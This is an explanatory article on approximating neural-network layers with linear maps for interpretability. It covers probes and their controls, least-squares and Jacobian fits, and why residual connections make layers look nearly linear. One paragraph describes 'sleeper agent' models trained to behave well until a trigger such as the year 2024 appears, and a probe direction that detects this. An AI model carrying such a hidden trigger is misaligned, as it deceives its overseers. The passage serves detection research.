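# Linear approximation of neural network layers as an interpretability method

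## What does a layer do, and what can a trained probe tell us about it?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a sequence of layers. Between layers, the intermediate result is a list of numbers called the activation vector. A small language model has several hundred such numbers for each token (a word or fragment of a word). Nobody decides in advance what the numbers represent; their roles come from training. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent and what the layers do with them.

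Linear approximation is one of the simpler interpretability tools. A researcher records the vectors that enter and leave a layer, finds the matrix that best maps the inputs to the outputs, and then studies that matrix. Matrices are much better understood than neural networks, so this approach is attractive when the matrix fits well. Where it fits badly, the layer is doing something nonlinear. An older and more widely used tool is the trained probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the activations. Much of the case for linear approximation starts from what probes leave out.

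### A layer adds to what it receives

In most modern networks a layer keeps its input and adds something to it. If h is the vector that enters the layer and h′ the vector that leaves it, then

h′ = h + f(h)

where f stands for everything the layer computes. The path that carries h unchanged to the addition is the skip connection, and f(h), which equals h′ − h, is the layer update. Networks of this form are called residual networks. ResNet, a family of image classifiers from 2016, made the form popular, and the transformers behind current language models share it. The running vector that all the layers add to is the residual stream. A transformer keeps one for each token, a vision network such as ResNet one for each input.

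A transformer layer makes two additions in a row. In the notation of two recent surveys, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, slightly simplified, they are

a = h + Attn(h)

h′ = a + MLP(a)

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head computes a set of weights over the tokens it may look at (in a model that predicts the next word, the token itself and the earlier ones), takes the weighted sum of their vectors after a matrix has transformed them, and adds the result to the token's own stream. The MLP block, which many papers call the feed-forward network, then processes each token separately:

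MLP(a) = W₂ σ(W₁a + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the vector into a hidden layer, typically four times as wide. The activation function σ then acts on each hidden number separately. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix W₂ maps the result back to the original width.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream after any layer equals the token's initial vector plus all the updates so far. Zhang and colleagues call this additive structure critical for interpretability because it lets a researcher split a prediction into contributions from individual components. The network is still nonlinear, because each update depends nonlinearly on the stream.

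A layer's nonlinearity comes from the MLP block, the attention weights and normalisation. In the MLP block, the nonlinearity is σ. Without it, W₂ and W₁ would multiply out to a single matrix and the hidden layer would be pointless. Many recent models, including Llama 3, use a gated block that also multiplies two transformed copies of the input together. The attention weights are nonlinear because they come from products of token vectors passed through a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive numbers summing to one. If the weights are held fixed, the rest of the head is linear. The equations above omit normalisation, but most current models rescale each vector by a measure of its own size before it enters attention or the MLP block, and that factor changes with the input. For one fixed input, as Barez and colleagues note, the factor is a constant, and most of the remaining operation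 can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The skip connection is linear because it multiplies h by one.

### Trained probes

The classic account of probes is *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio trained a linear classifier, softmax(Wh_k + b), to predict an image's correct class from the activations h_k at a chosen layer k of a frozen image classifier. Training such a probe is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local solution. They compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once without disturbing the system.

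A linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can predict an image's class from a layer's output. This can improve from layer to layer, even though a layer cannot add information about the image that its input lacked. On ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe error on validation images was 0.99 at the raw pixels, 0.94 after the first residual block and 0.31 after the last, with a nearly unbroken decline in between. Part of this decline may come from the set-up, because the probes read one averaged number per channel and the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048, which gave later probes more to work with. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 over the six blocks that all have 1,024 channels, and the number of channels cannot explain that drop.

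Probes can also find faults in a network. Alain and Bengio deliberately built a badly designed 128-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, with a skip connection that bypassed the first half of the layers. The network trained successfully, and the falling training loss gave no reason to suspect a problem, but probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half.

However, they also found that in a small digit classifier that had not yet been trained, probe error fell from 8% to 2% between the input and the later layers. Random layers can be useful to a classifier, so a probe may do well on a network that has learned nothing. A probe's accuracy therefore needs to be compared with a baseline.

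### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

Many language researchers used probes to test whether activations contained information about parts of speech, verb tense, sentence length and many other properties. Belinkov (2021) reviewed this work in *Probing Classifiers* and found the conclusions less secure than the probes' accuracies suggested.

A probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with random labels. Their real task was to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word, given the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can solve this only by memorising which word got which tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control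 task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Accuracy on the real tags alone therefore doesn't show that the second probe could have learned almost any tagging scheme.

The same control can change which layer appears to represent parts of speech better. Probes on ELMo's first layer had slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

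Control tasks rest on the assumption that activations cannot help a probe predict random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this after a method that looked highly selective by other measures scored 74.5% on a random tagging task. The doubt seems fair because each word always gets the same random tag, and activations usually encode which word they belong to. Researchers still use such controls, with adjustments. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position in the model's written reasoning, so that position alone cannot produce a high score. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat that control.

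A more serious objection is that a probe can decode a property that the network doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. Probes still recovered tense with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and were about as accurate on encoders trained on ordinary data of the same size. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the encoders started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

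Amnesic probing goes a step further and removes the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected the activations so that the directions the probe relied on disappeared, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the commonest label. Then they let BERT predict words from the stripped vectors. As a control they removed an equal number of random directions. Four of their six properties, with accuracies in per cent:

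| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The first and third rows show that a probe easily finds phrase starts, yet BERT predicts words just as well with that information removed, whereas removing part-of-speech information does far more damage than the random control. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the effect of removal. The last row is weaker evidence because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors leaves only 30, and random removal did nearly as much damage.

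The phrase-start result also needs qualifying, because the input included the word BERT had to predict. When that word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase-start information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random removal did. The intervention also came at the end of the network, and earlier layers may already have used phrase boundaries. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that unchanged behaviour does not prove that a model doesn't use a property, because a redundant copy may have survived elsewhere.

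A probe can only detect a property that a researcher has chosen and obtained labels for, so probing will miss anything else the network computes. Belinkov observes that this requirement ties the work to existing annotated datasets, often in English, and to prior guesses about which properties matter.

People who use probes know these objections and reasonably answer that, for many purposes, decodability is all they need. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agent" models, which researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt, such as the year 2024 instead of 2023. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly. They had computed the direction from pairs of prompts, unrelated to the trigger, in which an assistant says yes or no to doing something dangerous.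 Such a warning system doesn't need to explain the mechanism. Probes also suggest hypotheses that researchers can test by intervening on the model, and some pass the test. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites several studies in which directions found by probes could also be used to steer a model's behaviour. In Belinkov's view, probes with proper controls support relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted, but hardly absolute claims about the quality of a representation.

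### From the state to the step

Even a flawless probe describes only the content of h, not what a layer does. In ResNet-50 the probe error fell from 0.57 to 0.51 across one block, so the block evidently did something helpful, but we cannot tell from these two numbers what it added, to which directions, or whether a simple rule would have done the same. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) criticizes existing interpretability methods more broadly for examining static representations or intervening at particular points without describing the transformation between layers.

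Linear approximation models the step from h to h′. One runs the network on a body of text, stores many pairs (h, h′), and uses ordinary least squares to find the matrix W and offset b that minimize the sum of ‖Wh + b − h′‖² over those pairs. Whipp (2026) does the same for a single component in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitting the MLP block's own output "rather than a downstream label".

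Such a method is "probe-free" only in the sense that it needs no labels. The matrix is fitted to predict the network's own next state, so nobody has to choose a property or annotate examples of it. Because the matrix is still fitted to data, it can overfit, and it depends on the text that the researcher ran through the network. It can also have more free parameters than a typical probe, about 590,000 for a model with 768-dimensional vectors. A researcher can instead compute a matrix from a layer's derivatives, without fitting. The "parameter-free probes" in Belinkov's review are different. They extract a linguistic property directly from attention weights or from distances between vectors, which avoids training a classifier but still requires someone to pick the property.

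One of two common measures of success in this work is variance explained, or R², which compares a fit's squared errors with the variance of what it predicts. Suppose one coordinate of a layer's output has a variance of 4 across tokens, and the squared errors of the fit average 1. The fit then explains 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 of the variance. For a whole vector, researchers sum the mean squared errors and the variances over all coordinates before dividing, so a few coordinates with very large variance can dominate the score. They should compute R² on held-out data, meaning tokens not used in the fit, because a matrix with half a million entries can match a small sample by chance.

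Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in twenty has an average loss of about 3.0 and a perplexity of 20. To test a linear fit, researchers can replace the original component with it, run the model again and measure how much perplexity rises. This rise reflects only the errors in the fit that affect the model's predictions, whereas R² counts all variance in the component's output equally, whether or not the rest of the network depends on it.

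## How is a layer approximated by a linear map?

A layer has more than one linear approximation. One matrix best predicts the layer's output over a large sample of activations, while another describes the effect of very small changes to a single activation. The two can differ greatly, even for a function as simple as ReLU, so a claim that a layer is nearly linear means little until we know which matrix the researcher computed and from what data.

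### The least-squares fit

As before, h is the vector that enters the layer. Let y be the vector to predict, for instance the next state h′, with one stored pair (h, y) per token. Write μ for the mean of h, Cov(h) for the covariance matrix of the inputs and Cov(y, h) for the covariances between output and input coordinates. The matrix and offset that minimise the average of ‖Wh + b − y‖² are

W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

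b* = mean(y) − W*μ

In one dimension this is the ordinary regression slope, covariance divided by variance. In many dimensions, multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix replaces the division and also separates the effects of inputs that vary together. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the solution requires neither Gaussian inputs nor a differentiable layer. The fit error is uncorrelated with every linear function of h, so no other matrix could fit the output better on that sample.

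Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, describes the procedure for the MLP blocks of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of openly available language models. Balogh recorded a block's inputs and outputs for 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, subtracted the means, and stacked the centred vectors as the rows of two matrices, X and Y. Centring removes the offset from the problem, and the formula for b* restores it at the end. The fit is then

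Wᵀ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

with λ = 0.01. The term λI makes this a ridge regression. Without it, the formula fails if the inputs never vary in some direction, because XᵀX then has no inverse. If they vary only slightly in some direction, dividing by the tiny variance magnifies noise.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) makes the effect of λ visible. It factors X into USVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular directions in the input space and each singular value s_j on the diagonal of S measures how much the sample varies along one of them. In these terms

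Wᵀ = V diag(s_j / (s_j² + λ)) UᵀY

Plain least squares uses 1/s_j instead of the fraction. The two agree where s_j² is much larger than λ, but ridge pushes the coefficients towards zero where s_j² is much smaller. Because s_j² is a sum over 10,000 tokens, Balogh's penalty of λ = 0.01 matters only for directions whose variance is around one millionth or less.

The linear map should be scored on tokens that weren't used to fit it. Whipp collected between 15,000 and 30,000 tokens per block and held out the last 20%. With 15,000 tokens, this leaves 12,000 to estimate 769 coefficients for each output coordinate, or about 16 tokens per coefficient. In cross-validation, Whipp also kept each held-out portion contiguous, because neighbouring passages resemble each other and a random split would make the test too easy.

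### Why solve the equations instead of training?

W is the weight matrix of a one-layer linear network, so a researcher could also find it by gradient descent. Training would eventually converge to the same answer, but this can take a very long time on transformer activations because they vary far more in some directions than in others.

Each gradient step removes a fraction of the remaining error along each direction, in proportion to the variance in that direction. The direction with the largest variance limits the step size, because too large a step would overshoot there and make training diverge. Suppose one direction has a variance of 10,000 and another a variance of 1. A step size that removes all the error in the first direction in one step removes only one ten-thousandth of the error in the second, so the error in the second takes about 6,900 steps to halve.

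The condition number of the covariance matrix is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest, and a problem is ill-conditioned when this ratio is very large. Whipp reported a condition number of about 3 × 10⁷ for GPT-2's MLP inputs, and found that training a linear map on them could end with a much worse fit than the exact solution. Anyone who treated that result as the best linear fit would mistake the effect of slow training for nonlinearity in the layer.

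The closed form avoids this because it divides by the variance of each direction in a single computation, but it can still lose numerical precision. Computers often store activations to about seven significant digits, and inverting a covariance matrix with a condition number above 10⁷ can lose all of them. An SVD of X works with standard deviations instead of variances, which reduces a condition number of 3 × 10⁷ to about 5,500. Balogh cites the SVD's numerical stability as a reason for using it.

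Even when the fit is solved exactly, the data only weakly constrain the coefficients for directions in which the sample hardly varies. This uncertainty barely affects predictions on similar text, but it matters if the researcher then studies the matrix itself.

### Two examples with one number

Take a layer with a single input x, drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and let its output be ReLU(x).

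The variance of x is 1, so the slope equals the covariance of ReLU(x) with x. Because x has mean zero, the covariance is the average of x · ReLU(x), which equals x² for positive x and 0 for negative x. The average of x² is 1, and half of that comes from positive x, so the slope is 1/2. The offset is the mean of ReLU(x), which is 1/√(2π) or about 0.40. The best line is therefore 0.40 + x/2.

For R² we need the variance of the output. The average of ReLU(x)² is 1/2 and the square of the mean is 1/(2π), about 0.159, so the variance is 0.341. The line accounts for (1/2)² × 1 = 0.25 of it, which gives

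R² = 0.25 / 0.341 ≈ 0.73

A straight line thus explains nearly three quarters of the variance of ReLU, even though ReLU's only purpose is to add nonlinearity. ReLU(x) can be written as x/2 + |x|/2. The line captures the first term and the average of the second, but it misses the kink entirely, which causes large errors. At x = −2, for example, the line predicts −0.60, while the true output is 0.

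If the output is x² instead, its covariance with x is the average of x³, which is zero because positive and negative values cancel. The best line is therefore the constant 1, and R² is 0. But x determines x² completely, and a later layer could depend heavily on x², so an R² of zero doesn't mean the output is unimportant. A nonlinear function can also have a high R².

The score also depends on where the inputs lie. If x still has variance 1 but its mean is 3, then x² has variance 4 × 3² + 2 = 38, and the best-fitting line accounts for 36 of that. R² rises from 0 to 0.95 although the function hasn't changed.

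### Allowing only rotations

A general matrix can stretch some directions and flatten others. A researcher can restrict W to orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I, to test whether a layer only rotates or reflects the activations. Orthogonal matrices preserve all lengths and angles.

Finding the best orthogonal matrix W is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Schönemann solved in 1966. The solution, as given in *Rotate2Think* (2026), is to centre both sets of vectors, compute M = YᵀX, take its SVD M = UΣVᵀ, and set W = UVᵀ. M records which input directions go with which output directions and how strongly, and dropping Σ keeps the pairing but discards the strengths.

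A rotation can never have a lower squared error than an unrestricted matrix on the data used for fitting, but it may still be more useful. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares the two as maps between language models trained separately on different languages. The mean squared error was 2.258 with no map, 0.689 with a rotation and 0.439 with an unrestricted linear map plus offset. But the rotation was better at retrieving the matching item in the other language, with 88.7% accuracy on the standard test. This is probably because the unrestricted map reduces its error by rescaling directions unequally, which distorts the angles that retrieval depends on.

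*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also compares models with each other. Rotations used to carry steering vectors (vectors added to the activations to change a model's behaviour) from one model to another achieved 81% to 92% of the effect of the best linear map, which can also stretch the vectors.

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) rotates the states at each layer of a single transformer to align them with those at a target layer, aiming to isolate the nonlinear steps of a logical deduction. It explicitly assumes, among other things, that the deduction is nonlinear. However, rotation doesn't remove linear stretching, so the differences that remain aren't necessarily all nonlinear.

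A measure with a similar name can cause confusion. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, score the linearity of a layer with what they call a generalised Procrustes similarity:

score = 1 − min over A of ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²

X̃ and Ỹ are the centred inputs and outputs, each divided by its Frobenius norm, and A can be any matrix, not just a rotation. Because the squared entries of Ỹ sum to 1, the minimum is the unexplained share of the variance, and the score is R² on the data used for the fit. Dividing the inputs by their norm doesn't affect the score, because A can compensate for any scaling.

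### The Jacobian at one input

The methods so far need a sample. The Jacobian needs only one input and the layer itself. If f is the layer's function and δ a small change to the input h₀, then

f(h₀ + δ) ≈ f(h₀) + J(h₀)δ

where the entry of J(h₀) in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. The error shrinks faster than δ does, so for small enough changes no other matrix does better. How small they must be depends on how sharply the function bends near h₀.

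In an MLP block with ReLU, each hidden unit is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0, so the Jacobian is J = W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. J stays the same until the input changes enough to switch a unit on or off. A skip connection adds the layer's input to its update, so the Jacobian of the whole state is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the update. In a transformer, attention lets one token's vector affect later tokens, so there is a separate Jacobian for every pair of positions.

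The ordinary Jacobian predicts changes in the output, but multiplying it by the input generally doesn't reproduce the output. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) uses a variant called the detached Jacobian, which freezes gates, attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for one input, so that multiplying the resulting matrix by that input reproduces the output.

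### Averaging Jacobians

A Jacobian describes one input. To describe a layer's typical effect, a researcher can compute Jacobians at many inputs and average them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this for Anthropic's Claude models, over spans that run from a chosen layer ℓ to the last one:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

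The Jacobian is averaged over the source position t, the target position t′ (t or any later position), and 1,000 prompts. The argument for averaging is that a Jacobian from one prompt mixes a model's general tendency to put a concept into words with the particular use of that concept in that prompt, and that averaging isolates the general tendency. Backward passes through the network take most of the computing time. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the same kind of average, cites a finding that ten prompts give good results and that more bring diminishing improvements. The suggested number in the standard code is about 100.

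The two one-number functions show what can go wrong. The rows for the fit and the average assume a standard normal input:

| | ReLU(x) | x² |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative at x = −3 | 0 | −6 |
| Derivative at x = 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Average derivative | 1/2 | 0 |
| Least-squares slope | 1/2 | 0 |

ReLU never has a slope of 1/2. For x², the average derivative is zero even though the derivative is large at most inputs. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) make the same objection for real networks in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They compared the singular values of individual Jacobians with those of the average Jacobian in four open language models, and found that the average need not resemble the individual Jacobians.

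Ostrow and colleagues worked out that the size of the averaged response to any input direction is the product of three numbers: the typical size of the response at a single input, its consistency across later token positions, and its consistency across contexts. Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1, so a direction with strong effects that point different ways in different contexts almost vanishes from the average. The average is therefore useful for studying a layer's general tendency, but it can badly mislead a researcher who wants to know what the layer did to a particular sentence. They also prove that a direction can stand out in the averaged Jacobian while explaining almost none of the variance in the activations.

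### When do the fit and the average agree?

The last two rows of the table are identical, and Stein's lemma explains why. The standard normal density p has the property that p′(x) = −x p(x). Take the average of x · g(x) for some function g, replace x p(x) with −p′(x), and integrate by parts. Provided g doesn't grow too fast, the result is

E[x g(x)] = E[g′(x)]

where E stands for the average over the distribution. The left side is the covariance of g(x) with x, which is also the least-squares slope because x has variance 1. The right side is the average derivative. Yan and colleagues derive the corresponding result for vectors. If h is Gaussian with any mean and any invertible covariance matrix, then

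E[J(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹ = W*

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, use the lemma to compute a least-squares fit from a network's weights and an assumed input mean and covariance, without stored activations. If the inputs to an MLP block are Gaussian, so is the input to each hidden unit. The best matrix is again W₂DW₁, but each diagonal entry of D is now the average slope of one hidden unit. With ReLU, this slope is the fraction of inputs for which the unit is on.

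They tested such a fit on a small classifier of handwritten digits, modelling the images as a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit. When they removed the fit's four strongest input directions from the images, the original network's accuracy fell below 50%. Removing all ten directions brought it close to chance, although people could still read the digits. So the network relied on these directions, at least on an easy dataset that a Gaussian mixture describes unusually well.

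Language model activations are far from Gaussian, so the least-squares slope no longer equals the average derivative. Suppose x is close to −1 nine times out of ten and close to 9 the rest of the time. ReLU(x) is then 0 in the common case and about 9 in the rare one, and a line through the two clusters has a slope of 0.9 and fits almost perfectly. The average derivative is only 0.1, because the derivative of ReLU is 1 for a tenth of the inputs and 0 for the rest. The two values differ because least squares gives the rare large inputs much more weight than the average does.

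Real activations have this kind of outlier. Ostrow and colleagues note that transformer states contain heavy-tailed features and a few values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and they therefore reject the Gaussian argument as an account of what the averaged Jacobian measures. Yan and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. For any smooth density p, they show that

W* − E[J(h)] = E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) r(h)ᵀ]

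where r(h) is the difference between the gradient of log p at h and what that gradient would be for a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The gap depends on how strongly the layer's output correlates with this departure from a Gaussian shape. It is zero for a truly linear layer whatever the inputs look like.

On Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, they report that both the fit error and this gap shrink as the source layer approaches the output, which they take as support for treating the averaged Jacobian as an approximate least-squares map. This support is somewhat weak, because their formula for the total error adds a squared prediction error to the squared size of a difference between matrices. The matrix difference must be multiplied by the actual variation in h to become a prediction error. For the early layers, where both terms are largest, it seems safer to use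 least squares to predict outputs on typical text and the Jacobian to predict the effect of a small intervention.

### Fits over a neighbourhood

As a compromise between using a single point and the full sample, a researcher can pick an input and run least squares on only the stored activations most similar to it. For a smooth function, the fit approaches the Jacobian as the neighbourhood shrinks and the global fit as it grows. For ReLU, a neighbourhood between 1 and 3 gives a slope of 1 and an R² of 1. A neighbourhood centred on zero contains the kink however small it is. If the inputs are spread evenly across it, the slope stays at 1/2 and R² is 0.80, only a little above the 0.73 for the whole distribution.

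In high dimensions, it is hard to find enough close neighbours to fit the map. If the input has 768 coordinates and the sample has fewer than 769 activations, infinitely many linear maps usually fit the sample exactly, and a ridge term only selects one with small entries. A sample of several thousand activations may include many that are not close.

Balogh sorted 15,000 activations from GPT-2 Medium, a 345-million-parameter model, into 20 clusters at each of three layers, and checked whether replacing the MLP block with a linear map was consistently harmless in some clusters and harmful in others. None of the clusters separated the two cases cleanly. But the replacement used the same global matrix for every cluster, so a separate matrix for each cluster might still fit better.

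### Choices that change the answer

A researcher also has to choose the target y, which can be the whole next state h′, the layer update h′ − h, or the output of one block. If W is the best matrix for the update, then I + W is the best matrix for the whole state, and the two fits have the same error on every token. Their R² values differ because each divides the same errors by the variance of its own target. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that their linearity scores fell considerably when they subtracted the layer's input from its output.

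When a linear map is fitted to a single MLP block, all the fit error comes from nonlinearity, given enough data, because the block's output depends only on its own input vector. Balogh took the input after normalisation, so the measurement excludes that step's nonlinearity. A whole transformer layer also uses information from other tokens. If the map is fitted from one token's vector, most of that information's effect becomes fit error, even where the layer's operation on the other tokens is linear.

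The approximation also depends on which token positions are used. Most fits pool tokens from every position, on the assumption that one matrix works for all of them. Averaged Jacobians pool pairs of positions, and Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the total squared size. When they kept only the top 20% of pairs, the number of places where their readout showed a relevant intermediate concept rose from 18.7 to 22.1 per prompt, averaged over six tasks.

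Whipp varied the text by repeating fits to 36 MLP blocks in three small models on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles. Across blocks, the R² values correlated with those from Wikipedia at 0.95 to 0.99. They differed by only 0.03 to 0.07 on average, although one block shifted by about 0.20. The values for single blocks are less reliable than these correlations suggest. The eleventh MLP block of GPT-2 scored 0.67 with 15,000 tokens, 0.74 with about 30,000, and an average of 0.43 in five-fold cross-validation. That range is far wider than the standard deviation of 0.06 between folds.

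Researchers use different scores to measure the fit. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) trains a linear map for each component to maximise the cosine similarity between predicted and actual outputs. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a prediction that points in the right direction gets a perfect score even if it is ten times too long. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text, defines linearity scores with and without centring. Without centring, a map can score well by reproducing only a large mean shared by all activations. R² weights each output coordinate by its variance, so a high overall score can hide poor fits on many coordinates. In GPT-2's third MLP block, Whipp's fit had an overall R² of 0.996, but the median R² for individual coordinates was only 0.16.

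## Why do successive layers look almost linear?

In 2024, Razzhigaev and colleagues reported that a single matrix could predict each layer's output state from its input state almost perfectly in every transformer decoder they tested. (Decoders are transformers that produce text one token at a time, such as GPT and LLaMA.) The skip connection makes this less surprising, because it carries the layer's input through to its output unchanged. A layer that adds little to that input will look linear whatever it computes.

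### A score of 0.99

Razzhigaev and colleagues' linearity score is an R² computed on centred data. Scores were close to 1 in the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, and the paper's headline figure is 0.99.

Their published code also scores the layer update alone, and this score was much lower. They found that the updates were much shorter than the residual stream vectors, so states at adjacent layers pointed in nearly the same direction. They offered this as a partial explanation of the high scores and warned that the linearity was less straightforward than it first appeared.

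### How the skip connection inflates the score

The size of this effect can be worked out exactly. Let u be the layer update, so that h′ = h + u. Since the best linear fits to u and to h′ make the same errors, as we saw, let E be the mean squared error of both. Then

1 − R²(state) = E / Var(h′)

1 − R²(update) = E / Var(u)

where Var is the variance summed over all coordinates. Eliminating E gives

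1 − R²(state) = (1 − R²(update)) × Var(u) / Var(h′)

If the update has 1% of the new state's variance, the state score is at least 0.99, even if no part of the update is linear.

Take the layer y = x + 0.2 ReLU(x), with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. The best line through ReLU(x) leaves a variance of 0.341 − 0.25 = 0.091 unexplained. Multiplying ReLU by 0.2 multiplies this by 0.04, which gives 0.0036. The variance of y is

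1 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.341 ≈ 1.214

so R² is 1 − 0.0036/1.214, or 0.997. The update alone still scores 0.73, as ReLU did before, because the factor of 0.2 shrinks its errors and its variance equally.

The table compares this layer with two others. The "no change" column gives the score for predicting that the output equals the input plus a constant.

| Layer | No change | Best linear fit | Update alone |
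|---|---|---|---|
| x + 0.2x | 0.972 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| x + 0.2 ReLU(x) | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.73 |
| x + 0.1x² | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.00 |

One of these updates is perfectly linear and another has no linear part, but their scores for the full state differ by only 0.02. From the third column alone, all three layers would seem nearly linear.

This derivation doesn't depend on attention or language, so any residual network with small updates should show the same near-linearity, including an image classifier such as ResNet. In its abstract, *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* calls the property exclusive to transformer decoders, but the paper offers little support for that claim. Its analysis focused on decoders, and its limitations section notes that the results may not carry over to other transformers.

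### What should the score be compared with?

A linearity score for the full state needs a no-change baseline. Predicting no change, apart from the average update, leaves exactly the update's variance as error. The score for the update alone can therefore be calculated from the other two:

R²(update) = 1 − (1 − R²(state)) / (1 − R²(no change))

The share of variance in a layer's update that a linear fit explains is the share of error it removes compared with assuming the layer changes nothing. If the fit scores 0.99 and the no-change assumption scores 0.98, the fit explains half of the variance in the update. If the no-change assumption scores 0.989, the fit explains only about 9%. When a paper reports 0.99 without giving the no-change score or the variance explained in the update, readers can't tell whether the update is mostly linear or hardly linear at all.

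The simplest remedy is to report the update's score directly, which often gives a very different impression. Whipp fitted MLP blocks without the skip path and got held-out scores from 0.22 to 0.996.

An untrained network is also a useful comparison because it has skip connections too. If a network with random weights scores 0.99, we can't infer anything about what it has learned from the same score after training. Razzhigaev and colleagues did not report this baseline, but they computed scores at different stages of pretraining for models with public checkpoints, and the average score fell during training in all of them. The score therefore seems to be high early in training and to decline slightly as the network learns, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training makes transformers linear.

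The score should also be measured on held-out data, which Razzhigaev and colleagues do not mention using. On the data used for the fit, even unrelated random targets get a score of about d/n, where d is the number of coordinates and n the number of tokens. With 1,000 coordinates and 100,000 tokens this is only 0.01, but with fewer tokens the score can be badly inflated.

*MLLM-Microscope*, a 2026 replication, reports that layers are highly linear for both text and image tokens in its two models, LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, with and without the layer's input added to its output. But the sample came from only 16 questions and contained 1,563 text tokens. Each token's state has 4,096 numbers, and with fewer tokens than numbers per state, a matrix can usually fit even random targets exactly. The 21,964 image tokens are a better sample, although random targets would still score about 0.19.

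*MLLM-Microscope* also gives a score for the layer's update, which is its output minus its input. It calls this score "centred", although both of its scores use data with the mean already subtracted. The printed formula subtracts the input but does not rescale the result. The fitted matrix can absorb the subtracted input, so the "centred" score must equal the ordinary one. The published formula therefore cannot support a separate claim about updates, although the software may well follow the earlier code, which measures the update properly.

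### Why are the updates small?

Most explanations of why residual networks train well also suggest that each layer will change its input only a little. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) summarises several of them. According to one, skip connections make it easy for a layer to stay close to the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. A layer without a skip connection would have to learn to copy everything that later layers need. According to another, a very deep residual network approximates a differential equation, with each layer taking one short step along a curve. If the step is short enough, the position barely changes, even when the whole path bends sharply.

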